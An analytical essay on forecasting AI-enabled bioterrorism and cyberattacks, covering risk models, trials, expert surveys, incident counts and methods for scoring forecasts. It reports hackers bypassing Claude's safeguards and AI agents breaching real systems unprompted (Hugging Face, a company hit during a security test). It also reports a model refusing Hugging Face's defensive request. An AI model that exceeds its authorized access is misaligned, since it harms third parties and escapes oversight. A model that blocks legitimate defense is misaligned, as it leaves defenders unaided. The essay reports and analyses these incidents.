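Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model put the yearly probability of an epidemic at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, compared with Righetti's own 0.15% and 1.0%. The proportional increase is about the same as in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the institute also helped with Righetti's survey and both projects relied on similar kinds of expert judgment.

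With AI, science and technology graduates account for roughly two-thirds of the risk in the model, so the most important question about capability is whether AI lets another 10% of them make a virus. The Active Site trial is the best available evidence. Success was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval is an increase of only about 7 points, so the models of mid-2025 had probably not crossed Righetti's threshold. The comparison is inexact because the trial was easier than a real attack, since it provided materials and split the work into separate tasks, while a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks.

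There is much less evidence about how many people would try. Righetti estimated this from past cases and comparisons with other rare events. If people actually tried at a tenth of the estimated rates, the yearly risk with AI would be about 0.1% instead of 1.0%. The model also assumes that AI doubles the share of graduates and other people who try. Without that assumption, the 1.0% estimate would fall to roughly 0.6%.

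Even if the model is right, attacks would be too rare for the record to confirm it soon. A 1.0% yearly chance of an epidemic and a 20% chance that an attack causes one imply an attack about once every 20 years. At that rate, there would be a 60% chance of no attacks in ten years.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to use expected harm to set common safety limits for AI companies. It gives illustrative numbers for cyberattacks but concludes that the evidence on biology is "too thin to support a quantitative floor". That is a good reason not to base a legal limit on Righetti's 1.0%. The model behind that figure is still useful for showing which assumptions matter most, and a critic who thinks the answer is 0.01% can say which input should change.

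### The warnings of 2026 and the skeptics' reply

Warnings became more frequent in September 2026, but they were harder to check than Amodei's. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Guerra (2026) argued that scientists' recent use of AI to produce new viruses was a warning. According to the headline, there was "still a window" to stop AI-enabled bioweapons, but nobody can grade that claim unless somebody says when the window closes. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) reported that an AI safety expert had warned the *Financial Times* of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", a reference to the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed security experts earlier in the year. The warning describes a jump in capability but gives no probability that anyone would use it to kill people.

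MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reported in *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) ("The day AI creates biological weapons") that quite a few scientists think existing protections are sufficient. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that finding out whether AI increases the risk requires a sound theory of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that theory. The Active Site trial was a response to this kind of criticism, and its main result favored the skeptics.

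The skeptics' most common argument is that a chatbot can't teach practical skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that “tacit knowledge” covers very different abilities. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have.

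In the trial, basic skills were easier to acquire than the skeptics suggest, but combining them was harder than the virologists expected. More than half of the beginners who used only the internet learned to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on hands-on skill. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even with a free laboratory and eight weeks of paid time.

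The skeptics' other argument is that attackers prefer simple methods, as Bergen's review of terrorism since 9/11 found. Better AI doesn't weaken this argument, because someone who could make a virus with its help might still choose a gun. But the argument is about most attackers, and Righetti's model depends on only a few exceptions. Righetti assumes that, even with AI, just six in every 100 million science and technology graduates would try in a given year.

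### What is publicly known

There is no publicly known biological attack in which AI helped cause mass deaths. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic stopped this activity between December 2025 and August 2026 and banned the accounts. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work.

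These cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon. Research on a vaccine can look much like research on a weapon, and Anthropic said it had chosen to be overly cautious. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's work on such threats, called the cases "an incredibly nuanced situation", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, though that headline presents the weapon research as fact. Outsiders can't easily check the cases because Anthropic didn't name the researchers or institutions, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

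The users in these cases were researchers, while the only large laboratory trial tested beginners. People with training and equipment need less help and are better at noticing when an AI system is wrong. If they are the most likely to misuse AI, even a repeat of the Active Site trial with the newest models would leave much of the danger unmeasured.

The five cases also can't be used to estimate the share of capable people who would attempt an attack, which is the number most needed for Righetti's model. Anthropic selected them as notable examples, not as a full count, and none is a confirmed attempt. If every major AI company regularly published a count of such cases, using the same definition each time, the counts would at least show whether suspicious activity is increasing.

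## Forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattack and their record so far

Unlike forecasters of biological attacks, forecasters of cyberattacks don't have to guess how many people would try one, because criminals and governments attack computers every day. Hundreds of reported attacks have already involved AI. It is harder to predict whether AI will lead to a single catastrophic attack or only to more of the ordinary kind. Most people who issued warnings in 2025 and 2026 didn't make clear which they expected.

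### The "limited window" letter and other warnings

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many other companies published an open letter about AI and hacking. OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’* counted 116 signatories. The signatories wrote in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." They predicted that "in the coming months" AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated", and said hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet were at risk.

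The signatories gave no probability or amount of damage, and they didn't explain how to measure sophistication or how many months they meant. A large increase in small attacks would make the prediction come true, so it isn't a forecast of a catastrophe. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that organizations "only have months to prepare", but the signatories didn't say how long organizations would have.

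Other warnings are no easier to grade. In the RAND report *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) told policymakers to expect attackers to use AI but said the timeline was unknown. Rick Caccia, who runs the security company WitnessAI, expected the first major AI-driven cyberattack in 2026, according to *Twelve CEOs Share Predictions for 2026* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026). The table compares these warnings with the two statements from VandeHei and Allen's Axios column and with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

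| Who | Predicted event | Horizon | Probability | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND researchers, November 2025 | Attackers use AI | Unknown | None | Any such attack |
| Rick Caccia, January 2026 | First major AI-driven attack | End of 2026 | None | "Major" has no definition |
| More than 50 leaders, 2026 | Constant, highly disruptive attacks | 18 months | None | "Disruptive" has no definition |
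| Bridgewater, 2026 | Economically destabilizing attack | One year | One in three | No stated amount of damage |
| Open letter, August 2026 | More widespread and sophisticated attacks | "Coming months" | None | No stated measure |
| Median AI expert, May–June 2026 | Major harm caused by AI | End of 2050 | 62% | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, including accidents |

Only the forecast in the last row can be graded as it stands. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts when the event would happen, if it happens at all, and they gave a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying that by their probability that it happens at all gives roughly 15% by 2031. Bridgewater's estimate for a single year was more than twice that. Both estimates could be right only if an attack can destabilize an economy without killing 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage.

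### What attackers have done with AI

The RAND researchers' prediction had already come true when they published it on November 13, 2025. That day, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which its Claude model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The hackers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and some of their intrusions succeeded, according to OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic then detected and blocked the campaign. AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* uses words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" because the account came from Anthropic.

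The campaign showed that AI could carry out most of a real operation, so anyone who had predicted AI-run hacking by 2026 was right. It didn't fulfil any prediction of catastrophe, because the hackers were stealing information and nobody has reported that they shut anything down.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could secure their software. That June, the research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

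Seven months is a large jump for one model, but on the old trend other models would have reached the same level by about November 2026. Restricting access could therefore delay attackers by months at most, unless other companies did the same. The review is better evidence for the letter's claim that time was short than anything in the letter itself, though it covers a model's abilities rather than how people will use them.

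The largest known attack of the autumn began on September 25, when a hacker set AI agents to work on more than 1,200 websites and left them to run on their own (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The hacker spent about $5,000 on AI, or about $50 for each company breached.

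The cost to the victims is much less clear than the cost to the attacker. IBM (2026) found that a breach involving AI cost a company $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for breaches of all kinds. If each of the 100 companies lost $6 million, the total would be $600 million, or 3% of the $20 billion that would have met the damage threshold in Pew's 2014 survey. The total would probably be lower, because breaking into a company's website doesn't always lead to a costly theft. IBM's comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the extra million dollars, since hackers who use AI may choose richer victims.

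Other recent attacks had smaller reported losses or none:

- In October a hacker's AI agent broke into accounts at OpenCode, a coding platform, and spent users' money. Forlini reports that this affected 1.4% of users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700.
- In November India's cybersecurity agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that had triggered unauthorized payments at banks and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).
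- A hacker reportedly used Claude to steal Mexican government data, though OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) notes that the authorities denied it.

None of these comes close to a catastrophe, but they do support the prediction that attacks would spread. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) has collected 289 published reports of attacks in which hackers used or probably used AI. It lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. The number had been rising every year, so the signatories of the August letter could make this prediction just by assuming that the trend would continue.

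These are counts of reports, and journalists and security firms now look harder for AI involvement than they did in 2023. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent sources, and the list includes frauds with cloned voices as well as hacking. The change in what the AI did is more convincing. AI carried out attack work itself, rather than only assisting a person, in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. More publicity alone would not obviously raise that share from 16% to 45%, although attacks by autonomous AI are more newsworthy.

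Estimates of how many attacks involve AI vary widely. IBM's figure was one in four malicious breaches, but a report covered in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) put it at 84% for ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The two figures cover different crimes, and "linked to" is a much looser test than "enabled". An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) believed that attacks involving AI already did far more than $20 billion in damage a year worldwide. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from all cyber-enabled crime. The expert may still be right, because many victims never report their losses, but a yearly total doesn't show that any single attack was catastrophic.

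### AI agents that attacked without instruction

In some of the most alarming cases of 2026, AI agents attacked without any person having decided to do so. In July, OpenAI's agents went rogue and targeted the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

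Anthropic had a similar problem during a security test whose fictional target happened to share a domain name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into the real company, and AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* records that the model got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

These incidents are evidence about capability, because the agents got into real, defended systems. They aren't misuse, and they provide no evidence about how many people want to cause a catastrophe. A large enough one could still fulfill the Forecasting Research Institute's 62% forecast, which includes accidents. News coverage often mixes such incidents with misuse. Forlini's article, for example, discusses the Hugging Face incident alongside attacks by hackers.

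### Modelling an attack stage by stage

Risk models try to replace words like "widespread" with estimates that people can check one at a time. The most detailed public example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the nonprofit SaferAI and others, which covers nine kinds of attack. One of these is ransomware against small businesses. The researchers first estimated the yearly damage from a particular set of experienced criminal groups without AI:

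10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success = $102 million a year

The researchers got the 6.4% by splitting the attack into stages, estimating the chance of success at each stage if the attackers had got through the one before, and multiplying those chances. Four of the later stages had chances of 65%, 90%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 42%. The remaining stages bring the total down to 6.4%. An attack can therefore be unlikely to succeed even if most of its stages are easy, and AI that helps only with the easy ones will make little difference.

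To estimate the loss per successful attack, the researchers assumed that 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which makes the expected payment $165,000. Recovery costs another $650,000, whether or not the victim pays. The attackers therefore receive only about a fifth of the money that victims lose.

To estimate how AI would change each number, the researchers ranked hacking tasks from two standard tests of AI systems by difficulty. For each of several tasks, they asked experts what the number of groups, the chance of success and so on would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all easier ones. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and revised them. Murray and colleagues chose this procedure partly because it reduces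 overconfidence.

Collecting estimates from experts is also slow. One scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. Those nine worked on the small-business ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The estimates for attacks without AI had a firmer basis, because in all nine scenarios they came from published data and a human expert reviewed them.

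With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase for phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs. Expected losses fell for spying by the most capable governments and for ransomware against large companies, because the simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. The researchers suspected that these decreases were partly an error, since the simulated experts also tended to leave out the extreme losses included in the original estimates. Both decreases and six of the seven increases come from simulated experts alone.

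The researchers also gave the small-business scenario to the simulated experts, to compare their estimates with the humans'. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its inputs. If three quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of about 37. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated one.

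Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants worried that simulated experts were new and had not been validated. Many still wanted to test simulated experts, because few people know both AI and the relevant risks.

The SaferAI researchers warned against treating their results as a forecast. The model leaves out improvements in defenses and assumes that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. It also estimates average yearly losses, which are of limited use for predicting a catastrophe. At $102 million a year, the criminals in the ransomware scenario would take almost 200 years to do $20 billion in damage. Even if AI made them ten times as destructive, the damage would come from more than a thousand separate crimes a year rather than a single disaster.

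Two July 2026 studies from GovAI, an AI policy research institute, deal with catastrophes more directly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models malware that spreads by itself and destroys data, as NotPetya did. The main obstacle to building such a worm is getting a rare and powerful kind of software exploit. There is good evidence that people would use this capability if they had it, unlike with biological weapons. From 1998 to 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of systems, and they mostly stopped because better security made it too hard. If AI made it easy again, many would probably resume.

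The second study, by Matthew van der Merwe, is about the American power grid. According to the summary in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack would cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. The worst attack on record was therefore equivalent to about 100,000 people losing power for 17 hours, and a future attack could be much worse than that and still fall far short of a catastrophe.

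### Forecasts that have resolved

Few forecasts about AI and cyberattacks have both a probability and an outcome. The first three in the table are about incidents, and the last is about capability.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster costing over $1 billion attributed to an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | 0.5% | No | 0.00003 |
| Major cyberattack using language models, before 2025 | 0.4% | No | 0.00002 |
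| Government-linked AI attack disrupts critical infrastructure, before July 2026 | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating, during 2025 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

The first question, Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), had 82 forecasters. The 0.5% is their final forecast, when almost no time was left. Metaculus also scores forecasts over the whole life of a question, giving 0 for a constant 50% and 100 for certainty in the right answer. The community scored 95.1, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 3%. The 3% is a fairer summary of what forecasters believed over the 19 months, and it is still a good forecast.

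The second question required much less damage but still resolved "No". According to a copy of the question on another forecasting site, Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, an attack could qualify by causing one death or $10 million in damage, or by leaving a single hospital, government office or sizable company unable to perform its basic functions.

The third is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), with 67 forecasters. Its threshold was also low, since a two-hour outage or $1 million in losses could count. But the attackers had to have ties to a government, and spying didn't count. These conditions would have excluded the espionage campaign of 2025 and any breach by ordinary criminals. The question could therefore resolve "No" even if AI-assisted attacks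 doubled in a year.

These forecasters were right to give low probabilities, but three events not happening is weak evidence of how accurate their forecasts were. If each event had independently had a 20% chance of happening, there would still have been a 51% chance that none did. Two of the questions closed before 2025 and the third in mid-2026, so none covered the large attacks of that autumn.

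The record is different for forecasts of AI capability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. The best AI system had solved 35% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%. The median forecasts were much closer on four other tests, which covered programming, mathematics, computer use and AI research.

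These forecasters underestimated AI's progress in hacking even though three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that highly advanced AI would have extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. One reason was that many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. The forecasters did better on whether OpenAI would raise its own cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium, which they thought slightly more likely than not.

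As in biology, forecasters have underestimated what AI systems can do, but their low forecasts for serious incidents have been accurate so far. Forecasts of the losses that Americans report to the FBI will provide a better test. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast for 2026 of $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the medians were $46 billion and $70 billion.

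Those forecasts are less alarming than they look, because even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expects cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they have been growing. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% growth a year. At that rate, they would pass $85 billion in 2031. The experts did give a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more if AI progresses rapidly.

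### Defenders' gains and sellers' interests

One reason to expect slower growth is that defenders can use the same AI. The open letter's signatories pointed out that it can already fix weaknesses that have built up over years. These repairs are permanent, so a period in which defenders have the best tools could bring lasting benefits. But the hospitals and water utilities that the signatories worried about often lack the staff to make repairs, and an attacker needs to find only one organization that hasn't made them.

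Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face came under attack in July, it first asked a commercial AI model for help, but the model refused because the request looked like hacking. Forlini reports that the company then switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Supporters of such open models cite the case as evidence that these models help defenders more than attackers, but Amodei argues that they could lead to widespread and devastating attacks. One case can't settle this disagreement, but it shows that restricting a model can hurt security as well as help it.

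Many of the people issuing warnings would profit if others believed them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) notes that security vendors signed the letter. The signatories advised organizations to use the most advanced AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic sell, on their hardest security problems. Caccia, whose company is in the security business, predicted that a major attack would speed up spending on security. IBM also sells security services.

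This commercial interest is a reason to discount their vaguer claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. Banks and insurers also signed the letter, and they stand to lose money from successful attacks, although insurers also sell cover against them. AI companies risk stricter regulation when they describe their own products as dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which had no security products to sell, also expected losses to rise. Commercial interest matters most where the seller decides what to count, as with IBM's "AI-enabled" breaches, and much less for the breaches at Deere and Cummins, which outside researchers discovered.

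## Judging a warning before its deadline, or after a quiet one

Most forecasts of AI-enabled attacks have deadlines that are still years away. People deciding how seriously to take one can already check whether it is clear enough to grade, and they can lower the probability they give it as years pass without an attack. They can also look for events that should precede a catastrophe, such as smaller attacks and foiled plots.

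### What 272 experts forecast

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

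Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, which for 84 of them included weapons and cyberattacks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years.

On average, the experts gave a 21.0% chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by September 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. The estimate fell to 12% if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The 95% interval for the first estimate, 15.1 to 27.5%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and is not a range for the true risk. If experts of this kind share a bias, a bigger panel would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the true risk.

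The 21% estimate may be too high. Only 20% of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and other experts nominated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that worried people may be more likely to take part. The five levels may also have raised the estimates, since someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible may still put a few points on the last level. Even with the extra efforts, all 24 risks in the survey, including exposure to toxic content, got at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

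### Could anyone grade it?

Some outcomes would be easy to grade. The catastrophe would have happened if terrorists used AI to start a pandemic that killed two million people, and it wouldn't have if no attack or war did much damage in the five years. The definition doesn't settle many of the cases in between.

The survey defined catastrophic harm in ten areas. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses, "global democratic collapse" or a "total surveillance state". A grader can count deaths and roughly estimate losses, but has no similar way to decide whether democracy has collapsed. The scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion, so a cyberattack that caused $50 billion in losses would fit neither level.

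The scale also doesn't require the harm to come from one event. One expert in the study believed that attacks involving AI already did more than $20 billion in damage a year. At that rate, the damage from five ordinary years would count as a $100 billion catastrophe.

The category also includes autonomous weapons that governments use in war. If an army used AI to choose targets in a war that killed a million people, the AI might have caused many of the deaths or hardly any. The survey had no rule for how much AI must contribute to the deaths.

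It can also be unclear whether a small attack counts as the event a warning predicted. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned group used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. That attack counts if any use of AI is enough. It might not count if AI had to make a difference, because people built bombs long before chatbots existed. A Metaculus (2025) question about large cyberattacks required AI to play "an important causal role". This is a better test, but someone still has to judge what "important" means.

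These ambiguities make the 21% hard to compare with other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied roughly a 15% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. That event should be more likely than the one in the Delphi study, since it requires far fewer deaths and includes accidents, yet the estimate is lower. The Delphi experts may have been more worried, or may have counted wars, surveillance or losses that build up over several years. Part of the gap could come from comparing a mean with a figure based on medians, because a few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median.

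### How a forecast should age

If the yearly risk is constant, a 21% chance of a catastrophe over five years is about 4.6% a year, since the fifth root of 0.79 is 0.954. After a quiet first year, the chance of a catastrophe in the other four is 1 − 0.954^4, or 17%. The forecast falls because less time remains, even if the experts were exactly right about the danger. Anyone who still forecasts 21% by 2030 has raised the yearly risk to 5.7% and should be able to explain why.

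A forecast for "the next five years" works differently because its deadline moves. Repeating 21% every year would be correct if the hazard were known and constant, but nobody knows the hazard, and each quiet year is some evidence that it is low.

Consider an observer who can't decide between a high hazard of 10% a year and a low one of 0.2%. At even odds, the average of the two five-year chances is 21%, the same as the panel's figure. The probability of a quiet year is 90% if the hazard is high and 99.8% if it is low, so after one quiet year the observer should have 47% confidence in the high hazard. After five, confidence should be 37%, and the forecast for the following five years should be 16% instead of 21%. After ten, that forecast should be 11%. (An attack in the first year would instead have raised confidence in the high hazard to 98%.)

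The table shows the chance of a catastrophe over the rest of the five years. The last column is for someone who expects the hazard to roughly double each year, from 0.8% in the first year to 11% in the fifth.

| Quiet years so far | Constant 4.6% hazard | Either 10% or 0.2% | Hazard doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| 2 | 13% | 12% | 19% |
| 3 | 9% | 8% | 17% |
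| 4 | 5% | 4% | 11% |

All three forecasts start at 21%, but a quiet first year barely changes the third. Participants in the Delphi study weren't asked how the risk would be spread over the five years, so readers can't tell which column applies.

### Quiet years with weaker models

People who worry about AI often reply that quiet years with weak AI systems provide little evidence about strong ones. This is correct if they expected the weak systems to be safe. Suppose two people agree that the hazard is 0.2% a year until AI reaches a certain level of capability, and disagree only about what happens afterwards. Both expected the earlier years to be quiet, so those years aren't evidence for one view over the other.

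Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the opposite mistake the Lucretius problem, "the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience". They argue that analysts of advanced AI can't list all the possible disasters, let alone assign them probabilities, and propose systematically writing and refining catastrophic scenarios to fill in the list. This could reveal dangers that no base rate covers, but it could also inflate the estimates, since vivid stories and long lists of possible attacks both tend to do that.

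The reply is much weaker when a forecaster has set a date, because the date already included a guess about how fast AI would improve. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a dangerous model will exist by next year, and sees a 50% chance of an attack the year after if it does. The forecast is then a 40% chance of an attack by the deadline. If the deadline passes quietly, the probability that the dangerous model never arrived should rise from 20% to 33%. That leaves a 67% chance that the model arrived and no attack followed.

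Researchers can often test whether AI has reached the level of ability a warning depends on. AI matched a team of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test years before most forecasters expected. Anyone who had said that this level of ability would soon lead to attacks can't now explain the lack of attacks by saying AI was too weak. They can say that attacks require a higher level, but if they raise the level after every missed date, no number of years without attacks could count against their warning.

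A warning without a date has no deadline to judge it by. Lawson criticizes the House Intelligence Committee for warning of "Black Swan" AI risks shortly before the 25th anniversary of 9/11. A black swan is a disaster that hardly anyone saw coming, so someone warning of one can't say what will happen or when.

### Scoring a forecast before its deadline

A forecast that gives a probability for every possible date can be partly graded at any time. Let F(s) be the probability that the event will have happened by time s, and let t be the time when it actually happens. A common proper scoring rule, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is

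CRPS = ∫ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

The term 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The score is therefore the Brier score added up over every possible deadline, and lower is better.

If the event hasn't happened, t is unknown and nobody can calculate the full score. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, explain how to grade such forecasts fairly. They work at Australia's weather bureau, which has to score forecasts of when a river will flood even if it doesn't flood that week. One solution is to add up the score only as far as a fixed cutoff τ, such as today. If the event hasn't happened by then, the score is the integral of F(s)² from 0 to τ. The corresponding log score is −ln(1 − F(τ)).

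Scores after one year can separate forecasters who gave the same five-year figure. If the first year is quiet, the log score is 0.047 for the constant hazard in the table and 0.008 for the hazard that doubles yearly. Lower scores are better, but this difference should shift an observer's odds in favor of the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.04.

Some forecasters give a date instead of a set of probabilities. Taggart and colleagues prove that a median date, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, can still be graded fairly. One way is to measure the gap between the forecast date and the actual date, after replacing any date later than today with today. If the event hasn't happened by December 2026, a forecaster whose median was the end of 2035 has no penalty yet, while one whose median was the end of 2024 has a penalty of about two years.

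But they also prove that a mean date can't be graded this way. Two forecasters might agree about every year until 2030, but if no attack has happened by then, one might expect to wait another ten years and the other another hundred. Their mean dates could be decades apart, and nothing that happens before 2030 would show which was right.

An improper scoring rule can favor alarmists here. Taggart and colleagues simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail. Under one improper rule, a forecaster who systematically expected failures too early scored better than an accurate forecaster with the same information. The accurate forecaster scored better under both the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the log score.

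### Forecasts with a condition

The Delphi study's 21% and 12% are conditional forecasts. Each applies only if companies and governments act in a certain way. At most one of the two conditions will hold, so nobody will observe the predicted difference of nine percentage points.

It may be unclear which condition held. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the extra efforts short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Since the survey, Anthropic has withheld a model that was unusually good at hacking, and the US government has temporarily cut off foreigners' access to two others. A grader could count these measures as extra efforts and use the 12% forecast, or count them as existing practice and use the 21% forecast.

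Readers who aren't sure which condition will hold can average the two forecasts, weighting each by how likely they think its condition is. If they think extra efforts are 50% likely, the combined forecast is 16.5%. The difference between the forecasts may not be the effect of the policies, because governments may act only after the danger has grown. Attacks could then be more common in the years with stricter rules even if the rules work.

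A conditional forecast is most useful when its condition is met before the deadline, because researchers can then ask forecasters to estimate the risk again. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for epidemics after AI matched top virologists.

The predictions in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* are conditional in a different way. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it happened. Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors studied how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. In October 2026 they published nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may occur.

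The Delphi experts gave a probability and a deadline for a vaguely defined catastrophe, whereas the nine predictions describe what the first attack will be like. A decade without a catastrophe could therefore refute a high Delphi forecast but not the nine predictions. Once an attack happens, people can check all nine, though nine correct predictions about one event would be weaker evidence of skill than nine about separate events.

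People would also have to agree on which attack was the first major one. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former Boko Haram members told her they began using AI years ago. If "major" has no fixed meaning, people could ignore attacks that contradict the predictions and wait for one that fits.

### Small attacks before large ones

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that AI should make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it 1,000 times as effective. An attack by mail that would have killed one person might then kill two, and the government would respond with drastic restrictions before anyone could kill thousands. If so, small AI-assisted attacks are an early indicator, and their absence is reassuring.

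The post also gives the best counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that there may be no attempts between the time AI makes attacks somewhat worse and the time it makes them far worse. For example, if somebody attempts a biological attack once every five years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it by 1,000, the chance of at least one attempt during those two years is only 33%. Hackers attack every day, so small cyberattacks are a much better early indicator of large ones than small biological attacks are.

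For conventional terrorism, small attacks would probably come before large ones. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, about one in 25 kills at least 100. If AI-assisted attacks follow the same pattern, the first to kill at least ten people has about a 4% chance of killing at least 100.

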